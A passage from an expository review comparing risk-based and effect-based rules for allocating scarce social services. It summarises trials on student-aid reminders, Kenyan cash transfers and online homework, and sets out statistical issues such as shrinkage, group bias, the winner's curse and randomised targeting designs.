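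The risk-based rule tended to do better than random choice, but the margins of error overlapped in all five trials. The effect-based rule clearly beat the risk-based rule only in the Tennessee trial, which was by far the largest. It also did better in the job-training trial, but the margins of error overlapped. The two rules did not detectably differ in the other three trials.

Sharma and Wilder put this down to limited data or uninformative features. The headache trial, for example, recorded age, sex, years of headaches and whether they were migraines, which may have little to do with whether acupuncture works. A model trained on a few hundred people can find only large differences in effect, so its errors determine much of the ranking. Data from a trial of this size, designed only to measure an average effect, are unlikely to be enough for a good effect-based rule.

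### Ranking by effects that are nearly known

To see what better predictions might achieve, Sharma and Wilder ran the effect-based rule with information that no real service has. As in the Swiss simulation, they gave each person a score for each option by correcting the predicted outcome with the recorded one. The difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of the effect on that person. When the rule ranked people by this difference itself, instead of by a prediction of it from their features, it produced significantly larger total gains than the risk-based rule in all five trials.

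This advantage is probably far too large, because the recorded outcome enters both the ranking and the evaluation. Suppose that help does nothing, that half of all people have the bad outcome whatever happens, and that a trial treats a random half. A treated person who avoids the bad outcome has scores of

- with help: 0.5 + (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.5
- without help: 0.5

The estimated effect is the difference, 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. An untreated person who has the bad outcome also gets an estimated effect of 1, and everyone else gets −1. Treating the top half would therefore appear to prevent one bad outcome per person treated, although it prevents none. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that no service could rank people this way, and use the ranking to represent a model with a strong signal. The result is an upper limit on what such a model could achieve, and is partly due to chance.

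They also tested how much hidden selection an effect-based rule can tolerate. They removed up to 40% of the treated people, starting with those with the largest estimated effects, and up to 40% of the untreated people, starting with those with the smallest, then ranked people using the remaining data. The effect-based rule became less effective as they removed more people, but its total gain still matched or beat the risk-based rule's in every trial. When they repeated the test with effects predicted from features, the effect-based rule lost its advantage in the Tennessee trial, and the two rules ended up level. In most of the other trials, the distortion made little difference because the predicted effects carried hardly any signal to begin with.

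It is unclear how severe this distortion was. Treated people with large estimated effects mostly fared well, as did untreated people with small ones. Removing both groups makes outcomes look worse both with and without help, so the two errors partly cancel in the estimated effect. The paper, however, informally describes the removed untreated people as those who fared badly without help, in which case the errors would add up. Real caseworkers may also select people in ways that distort the ranking more than either version does.

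### How heavily the worse-off must count

A policymaker may care more about a gain to someone at high risk. Sharma and Wilder gave each person a weight that grows with their rank in predicted risk, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

weight ∝ e^(α × rank).

If α = 0, everyone counts equally. A person three-quarters of the way up the ranking counts e^(α/2) times as much as a person a quarter of the way up. Sharma and Wilder looked for the smallest α at which the risk-based rule produced the larger weighted gain, and stopped when the ratio e^(α/2) reached 100. The table gives this ratio for each α they found. A ratio of 1 means the risk-based rule did at least as well with equal weights, and "none" means no ratio up to 100 was enough.

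| Trial | Predicted effects, 10% removed | Predicted effects, 40% removed | Nearly known effects, 10% removed | Nearly known effects, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty in India | 1 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Job training | none | none | 26 | 1.6 |
| Throat pain | 1 | 1 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Headache | 4.5 | 5.8 | 43 | 18 |
| Kindergarten | 4.5 | 2.1 | none | none |

When effects are nearly known and the distortion is mild, a policymaker would prefer the risk-based rule only if they gave high-risk people vastly more weight than low-risk people. When effects are predicted from features, the weight needed varies by trial. In the Indian and throat-pain trials, the risk-based rule does at least as well without any extra weight on high-risk people. In the kindergarten trial, a policymaker would prefer it if they gave high-risk children about five times the weight of low-risk children.

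Individual entries are unreliable. For job training with predicted effects, for example, no ratio is enough when 20% or 35% of the data are missing, but a ratio of 1 is enough at 25% and 30%. Such changes more likely reflect small samples than a real pattern in who benefits.

Sharma and Wilder also summed the logarithms of people's outcomes, which corresponds to ε = 1 in Körtner and Bach's rule. With nearly known effects, the risk-based rule did better only in the Indian trial, and only under heavy distortion. They conclude that the main obstacle to effect-based rules is the difficulty of predicting effects, rather than hidden selection or concern for the worse-off. The results on predicted effects support the claim that prediction is difficult. The evidence that hidden selection matters less is weaker, because it comes mostly from the exercise with nearly known effects. They also note that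 someone who thinks the most vulnerable have a claim to help regardless of how much they gain may prefer to rank by vulnerability directly.

### Reminders to renew student aid

A much larger trial shows how badly a risk-based rule can do. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied community colleges of the City University of New York, where students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, sent randomly chosen students extra emails and texts that reminded them to file, pointed out that many people finish in half an hour, and told them where to get help.

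The bad outcome is missing the 30 June priority deadline. The reminders cut the share of students who missed it from 63% to 57% in 2017, and from 62% to 50% in 2018. Athey and colleagues compared allocation rules on the 2017 data, where half of the 25,167 students had received only the usual emails, supposing the colleges could remind only half of the students.

Their effect-based rule used a causal forest, the method from the Flemish training study, with information such as age, grades and credits earned. They divided the students into ten parts and ranked the students in each part with a model trained on the other nine. This prevented a student's good luck from raising both their own ranking and the rule's score, as it had in the exercise with nearly known effects.

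| Who gets a reminder | Share missing the deadline | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 63.5% | 0 |
| Half, highest risk first | about 61.5% | less than a third |
| Half, by lottery | about 60.1% | 50% |
| Half, largest effect first (causal forest) | 58.8% | 68% |
| Half, largest effect first (estimated from risk) | about 58.3% | about 75% |
| Everybody | about 56.6% | 100% |

The risk-based rule did considerably worse than a lottery. The effect-based rule that used the causal forest recovered 68% of the full benefit (95% interval 60% to 77%), so its advantage over a lottery is unlikely to be due to chance.

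The students at highest risk of missing the deadline gained little from the reminders. Athey and colleagues suggest a simple model in which a student files if it seems worth the trouble, and a reminder makes filing seem slightly more worthwhile to everyone. The reminder then mainly changes the decisions of students for whom the choice was close, because the others would either file anyway or still not file. In statistical terms, this is the constant odds ratio described earlier, under which the effect is largest at middling risk.

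This model produced the best rule in the table. Athey and colleagues first predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then estimated a single odds ratio for the reminder, and ranked students by the effects these two numbers imply. The rule is effect-based, although risk is its only input, and it puts students at middling risk first. It beat the causal forest because risk is much easier to estimate than individual effects. In simulations based on the same students, the causal forest did better only when effects varied much more than they seemed to here.

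Reminding the students who were most likely to file also worked well, and did better than the causal forest when the colleges could remind a large share of students. Nobody could have known this without a trial, because a planner could have made a plausible case for starting with either the most or the least likely filers. The usual choice, starting with the least likely, did worse than a lottery. People at middling risk may not gain most in other settings, since the five trials that Sharma and Wilder analysed show no such common pattern.

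The effects varied partly because about 31% of the 2017 sample were not enrolled when the reminders began, and the reminders had smaller effects on them. Reminding enrolled students first worked better than a lottery but not as well as the risk-based rule, so the effects also varied among enrolled students.

Athey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing recipients well matters less for reminders than for most services. Texts are cheap, and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone from filing, so a college could send them to everyone. The comparison is more useful as a warning about expensive services, which cannot be offered to everyone.

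### The poorest and the most helped in Kenya

Cash payments are a harder test, because many people think cash should go to the poorest even if others would gain more. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using a trial in rural Kenya. The trial covered more than 650 villages and paid almost $11 million to over 10,000 households (Walker, 2017, *Essays on Field Experiments in Development Economics*). Researchers chose villages at random, and every household in them that met a basic means test received a single large payment.

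Haushofer and colleagues used 16 facts about each household, such as its size, whether it owned livestock and how many meals the respondent had eaten the day before. They used these to predict how much the household would consume per person without the payment, and how much the payment would raise its total consumption. They could then compare the half of households predicted to consume least per person with the half predicted to gain most.

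Of the poorest half of households, 26% were also in the half helped most. If poverty and gains were unrelated, the overlap would be 50%, so poorer households tended to gain less. The overlap was also 26% for assets and 45% for income. With money for half of these households, a risk-based rule and an effect-based rule would therefore pay mostly different people.

Without a payment, the poorest half consumed about $500 per person a year and the most-helped half about $900, adjusted for local prices. Payments raised consumption by an average of $247 per household in the poorest half and $405 in the most-helped half.

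The difference in gains is much less certain than the difference in poverty. In one check using a slightly different prediction method, the most-helped half gained $132 more than the poorest half, with a 95% interval from $21 less to $285 more. Measuring gains per household also favours large families, and the most-helped households averaged six members, compared with three for the poorest. Food consumption per person rose by only $7 more in the most-helped half than in the poorest half, well within the margin of error.

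A planner who thinks that a dollar is worth more to a poorer person will choose some households from each half. Haushofer and colleagues assumed that the value of an extra dollar falls exponentially as a person's consumption rises, and varied the rate. The first column of the table shows what this implies for people at the two halves' average consumption levels.

| Value of a dollar at $500 a year relative to $900 | Share of the poorest half that gets paid | Share of the most-helped half that gets paid |
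|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 400 | 96% | 29% |

If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to the poorer person, the planner gives money to slightly more than half of the poorest households. To pay almost only the poorest, the planner has to value a dollar to them at least 20 times as highly. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households solely by poverty is unattractive unless the planner has an extreme preference for redistribution.

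The conclusion depends on the prediction method. The main analysis estimated gains with a causal forest. With ordinary linear regression instead, the overlap between the poorest half and the half predicted to gain most rose from 26% to 59%. The regression predicted that the latter half would gain $821 per household, but it gained $351, about the same as the $335 for the poorest half. A planner who relied on the regression would have concluded that the two rules largely agree, because it failed to find the households that gained most.

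They also tried to predict which households would gain most from payments to other people, within a village and between villages, but neither set of predictions was reliable. An effect-based rule in this setting can therefore take account of what a household gains from its own payment, but not of how its spending affects its neighbours.

### Do effect-based rules narrow gaps between groups?

These trials compare how much good the rules do, but none compares the outcome gaps the rules would leave between groups. Sharma and Wilder report total and weighted gains. Athey and colleagues report the total share of students who file, although their records include gender and ethnicity. Haushofer and colleagues report gains for the poorest half and the most-helped half, both defined by the predictions. The Kentucky finding concerns predicted time on benefits.

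For some groups, however, one can calculate the share that each rule would reach. In the Kenyan study, women headed 26% of all households, 43% of the poorest half and 20% of the most-helped half. Paying the poorest half would therefore reach 83% of the households headed by women and 39% of the others, while paying the most-helped half would reach 38% and 54%. Households headed by women are mostly poor, so switching to the effect-based rule would probably widen the consumption gap between them and the others, unless those still paid gained much more than the rest. The study does not report their gains separately.

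The reminder trial raises a similar concern. Suppose one group of students had an average risk of missing the deadline of 85% and another had a risk of 55%. If reminders multiplied the odds of filing on time by 1.4, they would raise on-time filing by about 5 points in the first group and 8 in the second. An effect-based rule would send reminders to the lower-risk group first and widen the gap. Athey and colleagues note that a planner may care more about students who are unlikely to file. They suggest giving these students' outcomes more weight, or using the estimates to identify students whom the reminders fail to help and designing something better for them.

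Trials rarely allow a direct test of the gap, but Hounzinhin and colleagues tested it using experiments on an online learning platform. In each experiment, students working on the same problem set were randomly assigned to one of two conditions, such as with or without a certain kind of hint or feedback. After excluding small experiments and those where students did not appear to be split evenly, they had 30 experiments with 21,557 students in 1,788 classes.

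The bad outcome is failing to complete the assignment, the reverse of the paper's measure, which is completion. The groups are students in the bottom and top thirds for correct answers before the experiment, so the gap is between low and high achievers, not social groups. Places were not limited, since every student got one condition or the other. The experiments can therefore show whether choosing by estimated effect narrows a gap, but not how an effect-based rule compares with a risk-based one when places are scarce.

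The benchmark is a rule that gives everyone in an experiment whichever condition seems to work better overall. Under this rule, 36.2% of low achievers and 18.0% of high achievers fail to complete the assignment, a gap of 18.1 points before rounding. Hounzinhin and colleagues compared five other rules with it:

- Control for all gives every student the standard condition.
- Treatment for all gives every student the new condition.
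- Best for each group gives low and high achievers whichever condition seems to work better for their group.
- Personalised uses machine learning to predict the better condition for each student without using their group. This is the closest to a group-blind effect-based rule.
- Personalised with floors does the same, but gives low achievers the condition that seems better for their group, provided neither group is expected to do worse than under the benchmark.

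They designed the rules using four-fifths of the classes in each experiment and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every class had been used for testing. The table shows changes from the benchmark in percentage points. A negative number means that fewer students failed to complete the assignment or that the gap narrowed.

| Rule | Low achievers | High achievers | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
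|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control for all | +0.5 | −0.8 | +1.3 | −0.1 to +2.7 |
| Treatment for all | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 to +2.5 |
| Best for each group | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Personalised | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 to +2.2 |
| Personalised with floors | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.7 |

None of the rules narrowed the gap by a statistically significant amount. The rule with floors did best, narrowing it by an estimated half a point, but the data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of 1.5 points to a widening of 0.7. Even a narrowing of 1.5 points would close only a twelfth of the gap. The personalised rule, which did not use group membership, appeared to widen the gap slightly, but this could be chance.

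Choosing the best condition for each group changes little, partly because the choice can differ from the benchmark only when a condition helps one group and harms the other. If a hint lowers the failure rate by 5 points among low achievers and 2 points among high achievers, both rules give it to everyone. If it instead raises the failure rate by 2 points among high achievers, the benchmark may still give it to everyone, while the separate rule withholds it from high achievers. This is good for them but widens the gap by 2 points compared with the benchmark. In other experiments, low achievers benefit from the separate choice, so the changes partly cancel when the results are pooled.

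Because the estimates are noisy, the rules will also sometimes give a group the worse condition. The estimated effects for low achievers were often large, exceeding 5 points in either direction in 43% of the experiments, but they were imprecise because each experiment had between 125 and 2,909 students.

Hounzinhin and colleagues then tested each of the 30 experiments separately, correcting for the number of tests. In one experiment, choosing by group clearly narrowed the gap, by 4.2 points. So a real narrowing is possible where the groups respond differently enough, but its true size is probably somewhat smaller, since this was the largest of many noisy results. The tests found no clear narrowing in the other 29, though experiments of this size could miss one.

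To estimate how far the gap could be narrowed, they also used the observed outcomes to choose, for each group in each experiment, whichever condition made the gap smallest. This narrowed the gap by an average of only 3.6 points, about a fifth of its size. Part of the narrowing came from sometimes giving high achievers the condition that was worse for them. Estimation noise also inflated the figure, so the real limit is probably lower. Choosing between two existing versions of a homework page can do little to close a gap that students bring with them. Giving low achievers extra help might do more, but these experiments did not test it.

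The average change stayed small when Hounzinhin and colleagues redid the analysis for the rule with floors in four other ways, such as grouping students by how often they had completed earlier assignments. The gap narrowed by between 0.2 and 1.0 points. The largest change came from adding 26 experiments whose assignment was less clearly an even split, and its 95% interval ran from a narrowing of 1.9 points to no change. The analysis is exploratory because the researchers did not register their plan in advance.

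## Errors in estimated effects and who bears them

In most of the trials, the estimated effects were too imprecise for an effect-based rule to clearly beat a risk-based one. Estimates also tend to be least reliable for groups with few members in the data, so an office that ranks people by estimated effect may pass over people in those groups even when they would gain the most.

### Why effects are harder to estimate than risks

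A risk is a single average, whereas a treatment effect is the difference between two, the average outcome with help and the average outcome without it. Each person's record helps to estimate only one of these two averages, because the person's other outcome is always missing.

Suppose an employment office has records of 1,000 similar past jobseekers, half of whom became long-term unemployed. The rate of 50% has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 1.6 percentage points. To estimate the effect of a course, the office runs a trial with another 1,000 such jobseekers and trains half of them. The estimated effect is the difference between two rates, each based on 500 people, and has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the course lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, this standard error is more than 60% of the effect, whereas the standard error of the original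 rate is only about 3% of that rate.

A trial needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes far more:

| What the trial should detect | People needed, equal groups | People needed, one group a tenth of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect of 5 points | 3,100 | 3,100 |
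| Effects that differ by 5 points between groups | 12,600 | 35,000 |
| Effects that differ by 2.5 points between groups | 50,000 | 140,000 |

The bottom row is more realistic, since effects usually differ between groups by less than the average effect. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, warn against planning a trial around a pilot study. In their example, a pilot with 200 patients estimates that treatment raises survival by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is 1 point, the main trial needs 16 times as many patients as the pilot suggests, and about 250 times as many to detect a half-point difference in effect between groups.

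### How error becomes harm to a group

Much of the harm comes from shrinkage, the pull of uncertain estimates towards the overall average. A simple version is

estimate = overall average + w × (measured effect in the group − overall average),

where w = V / (V + s²), V is the variance of the true effects between groups, and s is the standard error of the measured effect. A group with plenty of data has a small s and keeps nearly all of its own result. A rare group has a large s and gets an estimate close to the average.

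Suppose a course lowers risk by 10 points on average across many groups, and the groups' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. A trial includes 200 members of a small group, whose risk falls by 18 points, and 4,000 members of a larger group, whose risk falls by 14. The measured effects have standard errors of about 7 and 1.6 points, so the estimate for each group gives a weight of 0.33 to the small group's own result and 0.91 to the larger group's, with the rest on the 10-point average. On average, the small group's estimate is 12.7 points and the larger group's is 13.6, although the small group benefits more.

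An office with 100 places would then give them all to the larger group and none to the small group. If 200 members of the small group had applied, the correct ranking would have lowered their rate of long-term unemployment by 9 percentage points. Shrinkage ranks the small group first in only about 36% of trials like this one, compared with 71% if the office used the unadjusted measured effects.

Shrinkage pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average. Developers have a good reason to use it, because across all groups it usually brings the estimates closer to the truth. But it underestimates the effects for rare groups that benefit unusually much, so the office ranks them too low. When a rare group gains less than average, the office ranks it too high and gives it places that would do more good elsewhere.

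Persson and colleagues use COVID-19 vaccination as an example. Black Americans faced above-average risks but were under-represented in vaccine trials, so a model fitted to such trials could underestimate how much they benefit from vaccination and lead a health agency to reach too few of them. Adding group membership to the inputs does not help if the model's complexity penalty removes it, and fitting a separate model for each group can fail because the rare group has very little data.

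### Detecting and correcting group bias

Persson and colleagues propose a test for whether a model's predicted treatment effects are biased for a group. The test estimates the bias b, which is the group's average predicted effect minus its true average effect, and indicates bias if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

When the model predicts relative effects, a group's overall ratio is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their baseline rates. Suppose a discount doubles a 10% booking rate for half of a group and leaves the other half's rate at 40%. The unweighted average ratio is 1.5, but the group's overall rate rises only from 25% to 30%, a ratio of 1.2.

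In the example above, the small group's bias is 12.7 − 18 = −5.3 points. A second trial with another 200 members would measure the group's effect with a standard error of 7 points, so a test for bias would detect it only about 12% of the time. Failing to detect bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none in small groups, which are the most likely to have it.

An office could subtract the whole estimated bias from each prediction, but for a rare group this mostly replaces one error with another. Persson and colleagues show that, to minimise the expected squared error, the office should subtract only a fraction of it:

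γ = b² / (b² + σ²),

where σ is the standard error of the estimated bias. For the small group, γ is 28/(28 + 50), or 0.36, which raises its estimate by 1.9 points on average, to 14.6. The larger group's estimate hardly changes, so the small group moves ahead. In practice, the office has to estimate b² as well, so it will not know the best fraction exactly.

The researchers measured the model's bias for each country in the Booking.com experiment, where the outcome is a completed booking, so a positive bias means the model overstated the benefit. Five countries supplied over three-quarters of the sessions, and their biases were all within one standard deviation of zero, using the standard deviation of the experimental effects across countries. Among the smallest countries analyzed, the biases ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of this range is due to chance, because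 the measured effects are least precise for small countries. The company left out countries with fewer than 10,000 sessions, so the results don't cover the rarest groups.

Subtracting the full estimated bias cut the largest overstatement from more than 4 standard deviations to just over 1, but increased the largest understatement by nearly one standard deviation. The fractional correction reduced the largest overstatement by a similar amount without increasing the largest understatement, and brought the predictions closest to the measured effects.

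The correction shifts every estimate in a group by the same amount, so it keeps the ranking within each group and changes only how the groups compare. This works like giving each group its own cut-off. A service that is not allowed to use group membership could not apply the correction. It can also make the overall ranking worse, because a person's error may differ a lot from the group's average error. Persson and colleagues tested this on 14 million advertising records, with invented prices and groups based on how likely people were to buy. The full correction reduced profit the most, while correcting only the groups with a detected bias did not reduce it significantly.

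### Why the largest estimates disappoint

An office that picks the largest estimates will usually gain less than estimated, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several ways to measure it. Suppose two programmes would lower someone's risk by 5 and 7 points, but the office estimates 9 and 6. It chooses the first programme, whose estimate is 2 points above the best effect available and 4 points above the programme's own effect. The result will therefore fall 4 points short of the forecast.

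Without shrinkage, an office can give too many places to a rare group. Suppose everybody gains 10 points, and the office estimates effects for many kinds of people within each group, with a standard error of 2 points in a common group and 6 points in a rare one. About 20% of the estimates in the rare group will exceed 15 points, compared with under 1% in the common group. The office will give the rare group many of its places and expect a larger gain than the group will get. If the rare group is the one with worse outcomes, the office will also overestimate how far the gap will narrow.

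Choosing people with one half of the data and evaluating the choice with the other, as suggested earlier for the Swiss simulation, removes the error due to chance. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that other error can remain. They simulated assigning refugees to 43 places in the United States. Each refugee's chance of finding a job depended on the person and on the place but not on the match between them, so no reassignment could raise expected employment when every place was full. A standard analysis still predicted gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that studies of real refugee data had reported.

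They explain how this happens with an example of two towns, given here with invented numbers. Suppose each year of schooling raises a refugee's chance of a job by 4 points in either town, and that in the past nearly everyone went to town B. The records are then not enough to tell whether schooling helps everywhere or only in B. A penalised regression divides the effect equally, crediting 2 points to schooling everywhere and another 2 to schooling in B. For someone with five years less schooling than average, it correctly predicts a chance 20 points below average in B, but only 10 points below average in A. The model therefore recommends A and predicts a 10-point gain that does not exist. A second model, fitted to new data with the same penalty, makes the same mistake, so it appears to confirm the gain.

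Errors in estimated effects are largest where data are thin. Bastani and colleagues say this includes data on people with rare characteristics, such as an uncommon country of origin. A service could therefore predict large gains for the people it has the least data on.

A safer evaluation counts only the refugees whose actual placement matches the one the algorithm recommends, and weights each by one over the probability of that placement. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are known, but noisy with 43 places because few refugees match. Researchers rarely do this. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* over ten years that estimated the benefit of an optimised decision from past data. All but two used a model's predictions to evaluate the decisions, and 35 used the same model that had produced them. The forecasts for Swiss jobseekers and homeless households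 in earlier sections also relied on model predictions.

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) re-evaluated refugee matching with a range of methods and found that the predicted gains largely held, with no sign that the winner's curse had inflated the original estimates. One suggested reason is that the models pulled their predictions toward the average and so understated the best matches. Penalties on model complexity can therefore make a forecast too high or too low. The simulation shows that a model-based forecast cannot establish a gain by itself, but the re-evaluation suggests that refugee matching does raise employment.

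### Estimating effects through risk or directly

Estimating fewer things can reduce error. Philipona and colleagues used simulated trials to compare a risk approach, in which the effect varies only with predicted risk, and a direct approach, in which it varies with each of six characteristics separately. The table shows the typical error in a person's estimated effect when treatment roughly halves risk or, in the first row, halves the odds.

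| What determines the effect | 500 people: risk, direct | 2,000 people: risk, direct | 5,000 people: risk, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk alone, through a constant odds ratio | 5, 8 points | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Six characteristics that also affect risk | 7, 9 | 5, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Four such characteristics, plus two that affect only risk | 6, 8 | 4, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Three such characteristics, two that affect only risk and one that affects only the effect | 9, 9 | 7, 5 | 7, 3 |

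The median baseline risk in these simulations was 35%, so a typical effect was around 17 points, and an error of 9 points is about half the typical effect. The risk approach did better when outcomes were rare or trials were small, because both leave little information for making many estimates. Most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants. The comparison covers only simple regression models, but in the reminder trial at the City University of New York, effects derived from risk also ranked students better than a causal forest did.

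The direct approach was clearly more accurate when a characteristic changed the effect without changing the risk. In the last row, its error falls to 3 points as the trial grows, while the risk approach's error stays at 7 points. If such a characteristic is more common in one group, like the local shortage of welders in the earlier example, the risk approach still gives both groups the same estimate at the same predicted risk, because it assumes the independence condition without testing it.

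In small trials of 500 people, the direct approach understated the effect for the quarter of participants at highest risk by an average of 2 to 4 points, compared with 0 to 2 points for the risk approach. The direct approach would therefore rank a group with more high-risk people somewhat too low. Philipona and colleagues did not measure errors by group or how well either approach ranked people, so their results are only a partial guide for an allocation rule.

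### Learning effects while serving people in need

Better methods cannot make up for records that contain no untreated people at high risk. A trial would supply them, but many services are unwilling to give places by lottery. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise that gives everyone some chance of a place and people in greater need a better one. It works as follows:

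1. The service gives each person a need score u(X) between 0 and 1, such as predicted risk.
2. It sets a budget, the share of people who can get a place, and a floor on how well the places must reach people in need. The floor is a minimum for the average of p(X) × u(X), where p(X) is the probability that someone with characteristics X gets a place.
3. A computer finds the probabilities that give the most precise estimate of the average effect within those limits.
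4. When someone applies, the service looks up their probability and makes a random draw.
5. After the outcomes are in, an analyst compares treated and untreated people, weighting each by one over the probability of what they received. The service set the probabilities itself, so hidden selection cannot bias the estimate.

For step 3, the method minimises the average of

1/p(X) + 1/(1 − p(X)),

which measures how much each person adds to the uncertainty. The sum is 4 when p is 0.5, about 11 when p is 0.9 and 101 when p is 0.99. Lowering a very needy person's chance from 99% to 90% thus costs little in targeting but removes most of the uncertainty that person adds. The best probabilities form an S-shaped curve, low for people with little need, high for those with great need, and steepest around the point where a strict rule would have its cut-off. A higher floor makes the curve steeper.

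Wilder and Welle tested the design with records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Welle works for the human services department. One set covered 9,213 people eligible for housing help, and the bad outcome was four or more emergency department visits within a year. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, and the bad outcome was going back within a year. The effects were simulated, with help removing a tenth of each person's risk in the main analysis. The researchers measured targeting by the share of people heading for the bad outcome who got a place, and varied the floor to trace a trade-off curve:

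| Design | Targeting | Sample needed, relative to a lottery trial with the same number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery trial | Same chance for everyone | 1 |
| Optimised probabilities | 90% of the best possible | about 1.5 to 3, often under 2 |
| Strict cut-off, comparing people just above and below it | Best possible | 4 to 10 |

With a modestly larger sample, a service can recover most of the targeting that a lottery gives up, but recovering the last few per cent takes a much larger one. With a strict cut-off, evaluators can also estimate the effect only for people close to it, as in the Swedish evaluation.

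An effect-based rule needs estimates of how effects differ between groups, which require larger samples than estimating one average effect over everybody. If the design took twice the sample of a lottery trial with half the people treated, a service would need about 6,000 people to detect an average effect of 5 points, but about 100,000 to detect a 2.5-point difference in effects between two equally large groups. The design also provides the least information about people with very high or very low need, for whom evidence accumulates up to 1.5 times more slowly than average. A service that cares most about one group can choose treatment probabilities that minimise the uncertainty for that group alone, but it will then learn less about everyone else.

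Wilder and Welle also required the places to reach Black and white people in need about equally well. Without this constraint, targeting was slightly better for Black people. The constraint narrowed the difference and barely increased the uncertainty, because the two groups had similar need scores. It could increase the uncertainty much more where groups' scores differ widely.

Lee and colleagues adapt this idea to services with waiting lists by randomly assigning applicants to priority tiers. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of getting a flat before the draw, and the draw puts them in a tier where the chance is 90%. The design uses this 30-percentage-point difference to estimate the effect. Because the difference is due to chance alone, the estimate can be unbiased even if more people apply when their prospects are worse.

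Lee and colleagues tested the design on records of 2,317 people eligible for a county housing programme, again with simulated effects. It kept much of the priority for high-risk applicants with a modest loss of precision, which grew with the number of tiers. They then added a hidden factor that affected both when people applied and how they fared. This biased a simple comparison of treated and untreated applicants, most of all when even the top tier offered only a low chance of a flat, but it did not bias the estimate based on the random tiers. That estimate assumes that only getting a flat affects outcomes, not the length of the wait, which is hard to believe for people who have no home while they wait.
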